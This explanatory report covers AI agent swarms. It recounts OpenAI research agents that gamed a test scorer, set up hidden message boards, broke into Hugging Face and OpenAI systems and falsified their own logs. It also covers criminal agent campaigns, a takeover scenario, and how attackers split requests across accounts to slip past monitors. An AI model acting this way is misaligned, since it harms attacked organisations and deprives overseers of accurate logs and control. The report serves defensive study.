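It is less clear how much the break-in at Hugging Face depended on the number of agents. Only a few agents made the crucial discoveries. One noticed the restricted records, another found the login details and the first weakness, and another gained control of a server. A single persistent agent might have done all of this, given enough time and luck.

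Even so, having many agents would have made a discovery more likely. Suppose each of 500 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a particular weakness in a day. If their chances are independent, there is about a 92% chance that at least one finds it. A message board doesn't change that figure, but it lets all 500 agents use the weakness instead of only those that found it. The real advantage of numbers was probably smaller, since copies of one model tend to overlook the same things.

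Wijk and colleagues caution that they can't tell how difficult the milestones were without more experiments. The agents also never found a general way to get past the scorer they imagined, and some of their coordination may have distracted them from that aim. Anthropic ran agents in isolation for comparison in its test of 45 agents, but nobody did that with these agents. Some of the experiments inherently needed more than one agent, but the rest of the claim is an informed judgement.

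### How much the investigators could see

The investigators know much more about what the agents did than about what would have happened otherwise. By their third visit, they had the records of about 1,300 agents, covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. They could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to one of these agents.

The investigators had nearly published their report with far less evidence. Their second draft relied on about 285 records, which OpenAI later calculated contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They expanded and revised the report substantially after seeing the larger collection. An outside investigation can therefore depend heavily on whether a company invites the investigators back.

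People could not read most of this material because many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per record. A defender who had to examine a swarm this size every week might run out of money before the attacker did.

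Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained at least one false entry. The false entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would be harder to notice. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately use. The investigators and OpenAI may be referring to different logs, but readers can't check this.

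OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what the agents did after 13 July. OpenAI is the main source on those questions.

### Why nobody stopped the attack

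OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the version it was using in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring to catch this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well its July monitoring worked. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had already received one.

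On 27 June, security software detected unusual activity in the company's research network. The staff who investigated traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route to other systems. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. In late May, another team had seen an agent using a message board and had also seen some forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents were so active that the store stopped working.

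OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. A new board appeared the next day. The leaders who handled the outage did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

The safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products might also have helped. In a later experiment, its models were more than a hundred times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. But running many agents can offset some of that improvement. If only one agent in 10,000 misbehaves, a company running 30,000 of them should still expect about three, and those three can use a message board to share what they find with all the others.

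Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security system uses a language model to sort through warning signs, and several signs together revealed the break-in. The attack had spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not always happen before.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to process the evidence because it contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

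Hugging Face could see that a large group of automated agents had attacked it, but not whose they were or which model they ran on. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI didn't yet know that the agents were its own. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led its staff to the agents only on 19 July. A day later, they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack.

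It took about a week to identify the source, even though nobody made a sustained effort to hide it from human investigators. Hugging Face did not need to know the source to replace the stolen login details and shut the agents out. But because OpenAI was slow to discover its part in the attack, its agents could carry on elsewhere.

### Other message boards and break-ins

The agents had learned to communicate before July. On 12 May, during training, an agent couldn't download a file it needed, so it left a note in the software store asking whoever found the file to upload it. Other agents saw the note and began leaving their own.

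OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training that rewarded agents for working together through an approved messaging tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool found substitutes, and the training reinforced this too. In a review of one training run, the company found that the total amount of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

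This also explains why clearing the board achieved so little. OpenAI had removed the messages and blocked the route the agents were using, but the models still tended to improvise message boards. Wijk and colleagues add that such boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the problem probably isn't confined to one model.

After Hugging Face locked them out, agents turned back to OpenAI's systems, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of its research computers. On the same day, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to regain administrator access. They may never have been in contact with the agents that left it. So even if a defender stops every agent in a swarm, another group can resume the attack if it finds what the swarm left behind.

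During the cleanup, OpenAI disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data or its products.

### Competing interpretations

The attack provides almost no evidence about weak agents. Most of the agents ran on a research model that was among OpenAI's most capable, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also a frontier model. The agents found previously unknown flaws, kept working for days and followed one another's half-finished plans. The earlier experiments suggest that much weaker agents would struggle with all three, so seven hundred of them might have posted many messages on the board without getting into Hugging Face.

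The attack also isn't good evidence that spreading work among many agents hides its purpose. The GTG-1002 spies gave each copy of Claude a task that looked harmless by itself. But at OpenAI, many of the individual records were incriminating, because the agents discussed in plain language what they were attacking and why they shouldn't. OpenAI would probably have caught them if it had monitored each agent individually. The attack does show how much a group of strong agents can do when no one is monitoring them.

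The incident partly supports the argument, made in general terms by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. The agents at OpenAI were hardly safe individually, since many were looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. But messages from other agents led some of them to do things they had hesitated to do alone. Testing one agent by itself would not have shown how it would respond to "GO" from a peer, or to seeing hundreds of others already taking part.

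Some commentators called the agents a civilisation. The computer scientist Cal Newport objected that such language makes ordinary software sound supernatural, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* He first assumed that the "swarm" was a standard arrangement in which one agent starts several helpers. After readers pointed him to the investigators' report, he added a correction on 1 September acknowledging that many hundreds of separate agents had been running.

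The correction removes Newport's main objection to the word "swarm". The agents had different tasks, but they coordinated towards a shared aim, at least during the attack. He still has a good case against "civilisation". The main board was active for less than a week in the period the investigators studied, and its most impressive customs, such as signing messages, had spread to only a few of its users.

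Newport also doubts that the agents' written reasoning reveals their motives. Studies have found that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and models may imitate the stories about rebellious AI in their training data. This is a serious problem for the table of motives. It matters less for the main findings, which rest on what the agents did, including the messages they sent, the break-ins and the rapid rise in participation.

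One of his readers replied that describing agents as having beliefs is justified if it helps to predict their behaviour, as it does here. If the agents had not expected the scorer to check their methods, they would presumably have submitted the answers they already had. Instead they worked for days on ways to make those answers look legitimate, which is hard to explain as mere imitation of science fiction.

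Newport blames OpenAI for running such agents unsupervised, and thinks companies should stop. He points out that the model had been trained to cooperate, so it was not very surprising that its agents did. OpenAI's findings support this point, although training an agent to use an approved messaging tool is quite different from training it to invent an unapproved one.

Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a far more alarming conclusion in a personal essay. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers had seen in AI models six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects agents will soon be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled how it developed its next systems.

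"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody knows how to measure that distance. Several steps in Cotra's scenario also require abilities that the agents in July didn't show. They rarely tried to hide from people, their plans often failed, and many of them stopped at once when something ended their runs. Cotra answers that they were concentrating on an automated scorer, and could have seriously tried to deceive humans if their aim had required it. Wijk and colleagues did not test what the agents would have done with a different aim, so the records don't show whether she is right. Cotra expected agents to be capable of setting up an operation like the one in her scenario by about the end of February 2027.

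## Criminal and state use of agent groups (autumn 2026)

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but in the campaigns that investigators uncovered over the following months, people chose the targets and sent agents to attack them. Some of these people were criminals looking for money, and others were probably spying for governments. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks, though officials and some victims have confirmed parts of it.

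### Eight agents in a government's network

Over four days in July 2026, attackers used a group of AI agents to break into government systems in Taiwan. The Israeli security company Dream published its findings in August. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that up to eight agents worked in parallel, in 12 waves, using publicly available models. The agents took over 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They also got into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

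Each agent had its own target or technique, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). Dream found that the system also planned where to attack next, so later waves could use what earlier ones had discovered. That makes the group a swarm, even if the agents never messaged one another.

Eight agents working for four days do at most 32 days' work, so a single agent might have done the same work in about a month, if it could have kept going that long. But Taiwan's monitors noticed unusual activity in July, and a slower attack would probably have given them more time to respond before it reached the energy companies.

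Accounts differ on how much of the work people did. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN story that ChinaTechNews.com republished, cites the head of Taiwan's internet registry, who called the attack the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry called it a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents, so people may have done some of the difficult parts. The ministry concluded that the attack came from abroad. Experts suspect Chinese hackers, but neither the ministry nor Dream has confirmed this.

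### A hundred companies for $5,000

On 25 September, a Chinese-speaking hacker set agents to break into online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Over the next few weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 websites and got into about 100, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*. The victims included the tractor maker Deere, the appliance maker SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. The hacker reportedly did no further work after starting the agents.

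The tokens cost about $5,000, or roughly $4 for each website tried. About one attempt in twelve succeeded, so each break-in cost roughly $50. At these prices, an attacker can profit from businesses that are too small to be worth a skilled hacker's time. These figures leave out the hacker's own work in setting up the campaign, but the work per website shrinks as more websites are added.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, reports that successful break-ins came after about 23 hours of attacks. At that rate, a hundred break-ins carried out one at a time would have taken about 96 days. The campaign was only 24 days old when Reuters revealed it, so the agents must have attacked several websites at once.

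Some of the hundred break-ins may not have led to serious thefts. Deere said it had found no sign that the hacker reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected website held none. Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site that another company ran for it. However, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered the campaign and also found several other hackers using the same freely available tool. One of them had stolen credit card details.

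The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude and on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models are cheap and open-weight. We don't know which model did which part, so we can't treat the campaign as a success for cheap models alone. The mixture would also suit an attacker who wanted a strong model for the hard steps and a cheap one for the rest.

### The campaigns against Japan

In October, the security company TrendAI described three servers that attackers had used against Japanese organisations and left open to the internet. One ran CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program meant for testing an organisation's own security. It divided its work among 44 agents, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In a short period that month, the agents checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them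 in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format.

The 44 agents handled different parts of an attack, rather than all doing the same job on different targets. TrendAI doesn't know which models they ran on. The attackers checked 19 organisations for weaknesses, but may not have broken into all of them.

On the other two servers, people did more of the work. One attacker led a 24-day campaign, using a language model to help plan it and write tools. In one break-in, this attacker stole land records, passwords and emails from a mapping server that still had its factory-set login. That damage is clearer than any from the campaign with 44 agents. The other attacker, an experienced hacker, had run at least six campaigns since January and used AI only to write tools and scripts.

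Attackers also used ARTEX, another open-source testing program, against organisations in Japan and South Korea. Greig (2026) explains in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that ARTEX can turn any language model into a hacking tool. Both criminals and governments have used it. Because ARTEX is a tool rather than a single campaign, there is no one operator, set of targets or number of agents to report.

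An FBI alert of 13 November, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), gives the best figures on ARTEX's results. Criminals who used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. In another case, a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's backup service led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other customer accounts. The FBI also found that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

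ARTEX's developer, a Chinese security engineer, denied responsibility for the crimes and withdrew the program in October, after other people had copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of these panels, so the count includes more than attackers, but it suggests the withdrawal came too late to stop the program from spreading.

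### Other groups and a lone agent

Several smaller reports describe one person directing a group of agents. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes an operator who used 12 agents against organisations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries. In VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, a single operator ran 66 operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a group of agents collected thousands of login details in that time for someone seeking money.

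But a spy with few targets and plenty of time may need only one well-directed agent. Hackers with suspected links to Kazakhstan used one to help spy on governments in Central Asia, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*. The agent ran mainly on DeepSeek's models, and the operator could send it instructions from a phone. The hackers stole government documents and got into networks that run critical infrastructure.

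| Campaign | Agents | Models | How the agents worked | Known results | What people did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's government | Up to 8 | Publicly available | In parallel, with central planning | 85 accounts, more than 2,500 records | Disputed | Taiwan's monitors noticed it; Dream investigated |
| Online shops in four countries | Many | DeepSeek and Claude | On separate websites | About 100 break-ins | Started the agents | A NorForge researcher found it |
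| CyberStrikeAI in Japan | 44 | Unknown | Divided up the stages of an attack | At least 19 organisations checked for weaknesses | Little during the run | TrendAI examined an exposed server |
| ARTEX, many users | Varies | Any language model | Varies | Data on about 67,000 people in South Korea | Chose targets and supervised | Victims and researchers reported attacks |
| Central Asian governments | 1 | Mainly DeepSeek | Alone | Stolen documents, access to networks | Gave instructions throughout | Researchers found an exposed server |

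It is rarely clear what stopped these campaigns, or whether anything did. ThreatRoundup notes that people generally still choose the targets and supervise the agents, so blocking one group leaves its operator free to start another.

Much of the evidence also comes from servers that attackers failed to secure, including the evidence used by TrendAI, VULONE and the researchers who found the Central Asian campaign. Researchers can learn far more about how an operation worked from such servers than from a victim's records. But this evidence comes from careless attackers, and more careful ones may organise their agents differently. Agents' reports of success also need checking, since Claude invented some of its results during the GTG-1002 campaign.

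### How large the rise is

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, issued the clearest official statement on 24 November. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) deals with attacks that use programs like ARTEX. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and these had affected organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attacks disabled systems, while others gave the attackers a foothold for later (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

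Three weeks earlier, British officials had sounded less certain. They pointed to the growing number of software flaws AI was uncovering, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting flaws, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements can both be true, because software companies were finding and fixing many new flaws while attackers with agents were mostly looking for old ones that nobody had fixed.

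Japan's figures give a better idea of scale. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven a day in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but the total includes attacks of every kind. One attack can also produce many reports. If a hacker breaks into a supplier that holds data for 40 companies, all 40 may report it. The eightfold rise in reports could therefore come from a much smaller rise in attacks.

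On 5 December, the FBI warned of attacks on critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes a broad shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". "Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order tells American agencies to use for artificial intelligence, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

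The FBI didn't name any victims or suspects, or say how many attacks there had been. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said that same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies. Three governments have reported the same trend within about two months, but only Japan has given a figure, and its figure doesn't separate attacks by agents from other attacks.

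### Cheap models that anyone can run

According to the NCSC, these attacks had become so cheap because attackers could combine free hacking programs with capable open models, or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers. Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves escape supervision, but if they pay a provider to run it, as the hacker with the $5,000 bill may have done, the provider could still notice the attack.

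Some attackers also try to avoid paying for computation. The attacker behind the 24-day campaign in Japan was looking for AI services to break into, apparently to get a lot of cheap computation. In October, hackers broke into the accounts of 1.4% of users of OpenCode, an AI coding service, and spent their money. Forlini reports that some users lost as much as $1,700. If attackers can make other people pay for their agents, as Mirai's operators did with cameras and routers, the price of tokens will do less to limit the size of a swarm.

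Open-weight models are cheap, and the research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October that they were only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). The best model that anyone could download that day was therefore roughly as good at hacking as the best closed models had been in March or April, and probably better than the version of Claude that the GTG-1002 spies had used a year earlier.

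This makes the autumn campaigns poor evidence that many weak agents can match a strong one, because an attacker using the latest open-weight model has agents that would have counted as frontier agents not long before. The campaigns do support the worry that restrictions on a frontier model may delay its misuse by only about half a year.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to make its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before release. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot therefore gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at ordinary programming.

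Repeated attempts could make up for a loss of that size. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a single attempt at the higher rate. The advantage would be smaller if the attempts tended to fail together, but an attacker who has the weights can also train the model on the missing material. Removing that material should therefore slow down attackers with little skill or money more than well-funded ones.

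People disagree about whether open-weight models should face tighter limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that they could lead to widespread and devastating cyberattacks and said that governments may need to restrict them. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from such restrictions. Others reply that defenders need open models more than attackers do, and point to Hugging Face, which had to use one to analyse the July attack after commercial models refused. That is a good reason to give defenders a model that won't refuse them, but a company could do so without letting everyone download it.

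### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The NCSC judged that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their agents used tools any typical attacker could already get. Attacks had changed because agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from their failures at once and cost little to run in large numbers. It added that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed and scale rather than change their goals.

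TrendAI reached a similar conclusion from the attackers' own servers, writing that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". For example, the owner of the server that held the stolen land records could have prevented the theft by changing a password, whether a person or 44 agents tried the old one.

Fagerland was more impressed by the agents he studied. He told Reuters that some of their solutions were not straightforward and went beyond what an amateur could do by copying others' methods. This doesn't quite contradict the NCSC, because an agent can find a clever route through a series of well-known weaknesses, and fixing any one of them may still block it. But his account suggests that a person with little skill can now carry out attacks that used to need an expert, which matters even if experts have known the methods for years.

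"Nearly all preventable" is also less reassuring when agents can check every account and server. Suppose a company has 1,000 that an attacker can reach, and good practice has secured all but five. An attacker with time to check 50 at random has about a 23% chance of finding a weak one. Agents that check all 1,000 will find all five. The company's security hasn't got worse, but it no longer stops most attackers. Securing every account and server all the time would solve this, but few organisations can do it.

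Speed has a similar effect. If an attacker needs less than three hours to gain privileged access, even a company that sensibly fixes urgent flaws within a day and reads its alerts every morning may find out only after the attacker has copied its files.

The NCSC's judgement also covers only the attacks it has seen. It said these are easy to detect because the agents make so much noise, but warned that future programs might be designed for stealth. In December it published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), about how frontier models change the risk for every organisation. David Chismon, one of the officials behind the November statement, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first. The agency therefore seems to regard good practice as the best available defence against today's attacks, but doesn't promise that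 it will be enough against future ones.

### Coordination or volume

One way to judge what coordination contributed is to imagine the same agents unable to share anything. That would probably have made little difference to the hacker who attacked 1,200 websites. A password from a tractor company doesn't help an agent break into a shop that sells vacuum cleaners, so independent agents could have worked through the list just as well. The harm came from the number of attacks, which were cheap enough to be worthwhile even with a success rate of one in twelve.

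Coordination probably mattered more in Taiwan. The attackers moved from government accounts into connected organisations, and an agent that couldn't use what others had found would have had to start again at each one. Even there, nobody has compared the group with a single agent, and investigators of a finished attack can see only the arrangement the attacker used.

The 44 agents in Japan are harder to judge. They depended on one another, since one could not check a weakness until another had found it. But programmers also divide ordinary software into stages, and one agent could perhaps have carried out all the stages in turn. The advantage may have been volume, because the process could run again for the next organisation without anyone redesigning it.

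The ConnectWise case shows another way to reach many victims without a large group or much coordination. An attacker who gets into a service that thousands of organisations use can try all of those organisations' accounts from there, so the number of victims depends on how many customers the service has.

None of these campaigns clearly overwhelmed a defence the way a botnet overwhelms a website. The agents attacked many organisations, and most victims faced only a few agents. The investigators and repair teams who help victims recover are more likely to be overwhelmed, because the work from many small attacks can add up. Japan's figures show how quickly the number of people asking for help can grow, but not whether these teams have been overwhelmed.

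## How defences are changing

The NCSC judged that good practice may stop most of today's attacks, but some defences fail once an attacker can open enough accounts. Others work equally well however many agents the attacker has, and a few work better against a large group than against a single agent.

| Defence | Against one strong attacker | Against many weak agents |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Closes known flaws, but the attacker may find new ones | One patch stops every agent that needs the flaw, but the agents may find any system without it |
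| Access control | Limits the damage after a break-in | Limits the damage unless agents can pool their access |
| Limits per account | Slow the attacker down | Fail if new accounts are cheap |
| Per-agent monitoring | Works unless the agent can deceive the monitor | Misses a plan whose parts look harmless |
| Group-level detection | Adds little | Can expose the group if the defender can link its accounts |
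| Verified identities | Fail if the attacker steals one | Make large numbers more expensive |
| Information shared between AI companies | Helps if the attacker changes provider | Helps if the agents use several companies' models |
| Testing models in groups | Adds little | Can reveal dangers that individual tests miss |

### Patching and access control

Weak agents depend heavily on known flaws because they are less likely to discover new ones. Burton (2026) describes a recent example in *The Good Chocolate*, a newsletter from Talos, Cisco's security research group. Talos researchers examined a server that a hacking group had left exposed. The group had used AI tools and scanned more than 650,000 systems, but this broad search achieved little. The group did much better when it used language models to focus on particular flaws that were already public.

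Patching those flaws would have blocked the most productive part of the campaign. It would be less effective against an attacker whose model can find new flaws, as Mythos Preview can. Patching is therefore a better defence against weak agents than against a strong one, as long as the defender patches every system.

Access control limits what attackers can do after they get in. The security company Fidelis describes a case in which agents tried to plant a hidden way back into a victim's systems but failed because the change needed approval from a second human reviewer. The account is second-hand and covers only one blocked step, and the same attackers did obtain the victim's cloud access keys. But extra agents can't easily overcome this kind of defence, because none of them can supply the human approval. The weak point is the reviewer, who might approve a bad change after seeing a hundred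 harmless ones.

### Limits on each account

Per-account limits work against a group only if accounts are hard to get. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a defence based on each user's activity over several sessions. An attacker could get around it by changing accounts, but would have to set up each new one and might need another payment method or proof of identity.

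Anthropic has seen attackers accept that cost on a large scale. Its September 2026 report describes illicit distillation, in which a company secretly collects answers from a competitor's model to train its own. These campaigns were not break-ins, but defenders had the same problem of recognising one customer behind many accounts. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first.

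At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account. A daily limit could have reduced that number. But in another campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, 5,380 accounts sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days, an average of fewer than six a day per account. A limit strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many ordinary users.

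Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to a single organisation so that it can act against all of them together. It can also require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who don't.

### Monitoring one agent at a time

A single agent can split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, measured how much harder the attack is to detect when the attacker spreads those requests over separate accounts. Their monitor was a language model that read one conversation at a time. At modest false-alarm rates, it caught almost every attack in which the requests followed one another in the same conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate accounts.

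To hide the task, the attacker therefore had to split it and also keep the monitor from seeing the parts together. The agents doing the work ran on GPT-5.2, a capable model, so the experiment shows how well a group can hide rather than what weak agents can do.

Monitoring each agent separately is still useful when agents don't disguise their work, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly didn't. A very capable agent might deceive its monitor without help from other agents, but this experiment did not test that.

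### How weak signals add up

Analysing accounts as a group can make larger swarms easier to detect. Suppose a defender is examining 100 accounts that may belong to one attacker. Each behaves in a way that is slightly more common in coordinated campaigns than among ordinary users. The strength of this evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the behaviour if the account belongs to a campaign, divided by its probability if the account belongs to an ordinary user.

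If the natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.1, the ratio is about 1.105, so one such account raises the odds of a campaign by only 10.5%, far too little to justify a ban. But the ratios multiply, so 100 such accounts raise the odds by a factor of e^(100 × 0.1), or about 22,000.

Whether that is enough depends on how common campaigns are. If only one in 10,000 groups like this is a campaign, the evidence raises the probability that this group is one to about 69%. That probability would be only about 1.5% with 50 accounts, and above 99.99% with 200. An attacker who doubles the number of agents without changing their behaviour can therefore make the group much easier to detect.

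The calculation assumes that the defender has already linked the accounts, for example through a shared payment card. The link must not depend on the behaviour the defender is measuring, because the 100 oddest accounts out of a million will always look suspicious as a group, even if no campaign exists.

It also assumes that the signals are independent. If 100 students have the same homework deadline, they may all ask similar questions on the same evening. If their accounts provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, the odds rise by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.6, instead of 22,000.

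An attacker can try to weaken the signals by mixing harmful requests with ordinary ones. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) calculates how much this can hide. Suppose a fraction p of ordinary users' requests are of the kind the attacker needs, so n requests would normally include about pn of them. If the defender knows which accounts to watch and accepts a false-alarm rate of α, the attacker can add only about √(2p(1 − p)n ln(1/α)) more before the best possible test is likely to detect the excess.

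Khilar's example has 1,640 requests a week for 12 weeks, with p = 1.48% and α = 1%. About 291 useful requests would look normal, and the attacker could hide about 51 more. This extra number grows with the square root of traffic, so doubling it would take four times as much traffic. The attacker would therefore spend most of their money on requests that contribute nothing to the attack. They can hide more if the defender doesn't know which accounts to watch.

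### Group-level detection in practice

Brown and colleagues also built a monitor that looks across accounts. It works in four steps:

1. A language model scores each request for signs of misuse.
2. Software places the request in a group with others that have a similar meaning, whichever accounts they came from.
3. The group builds up a record of its most suspicious requests.
4. When there is enough evidence, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

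Researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic and compared a monitor that worked in several steps with one that read each conversation separately. Most requests never reach the first monitor's last step, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Ordinary conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
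| 10 | Across accounts | 81 to 87% | 2.4 to 3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The group monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But its advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows very large, and a real service may have many thousands of innocent conversations for every malicious one. False alarms would also be a problem, because a service that wrongly refused 1.5% of 10 million daily conversations would turn away 150,000 a day.

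Six people who could see how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it with more than 100,000 attacks, including ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. The monitor became more likely to flag a harmful request as related activity built up in other sessions, because the attackers kept reusing variants of earlier attempts. This supports the idea that making many attempts can expose an attacker, although Brown and colleagues say that someone who works hard at disguise can still get part of an attack past the monitor.

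Khilar tested a harder case, in which the provider sees only users' requests and can't link accounts through payments or internet addresses. The tests used real users from a public log of chatbot conversations and hid among them 50 accounts that were working together to copy a model. Khilar designed the detectors on earlier weeks of data, then tested them once on 17 later weeks. The best detector caught simple campaigns every week and raised false alarms in about 2% of tests. In the earlier weeks, monitors that examined one account at a time had caught almost none.

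Attackers could avoid every detector by making their requests look like those of ordinary users, but doing so left them with at most 42% of the benefit in these tests. A more serious limit is that the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use, and 50 accounts among a large provider's millions would be a far smaller share.

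Linking some of a campaign's accounts by other means could help defenders find the rest. In a test that assumed the defender knew the campaign's size, Khilar's method could find nearly all the remaining accounts when given 30% of them. An investigator who connects 15 of 50 accounts through a stolen credit card might therefore be able to identify most of the others from their requests.

However good its software, a provider can catch only a limited share of campaigns if innocent users sometimes behave the same way. Suppose that in 10% of weeks, some innocent group behaves exactly like a campaign, and the provider will accept a false alarm in only 1% of weeks. Because no test can tell the two apart, the provider must flag both at the same rate. It can flag at most one in ten of the innocent groups, so it will catch at most one in ten campaigns.

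The organisation under attack can also look for groups. Stanley, in *Operation-Level Security for the Swarm Era*, argues that companies should copy fraud investigators, who have long looked for connections between events that seem normal on their own. Useful clues include the order and timing of accounts' actions. Stanley considers simultaneous changes the strongest clue. If fifty seemingly unrelated customers all switch from phone to chat an hour after a company tightens its phone checks, they are probably connected.

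### Other ways a swarm gives itself away

Attackers need only one way in, but they then have to avoid detection at every later step, so two seemingly conflicting statements from Cisco Talos can both be right. Talos researcher Nick Biasini told Burton that defending with AI agents is very hard because defenders have to keep everyone out. Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* points out that defenders have to notice an intruder only once.

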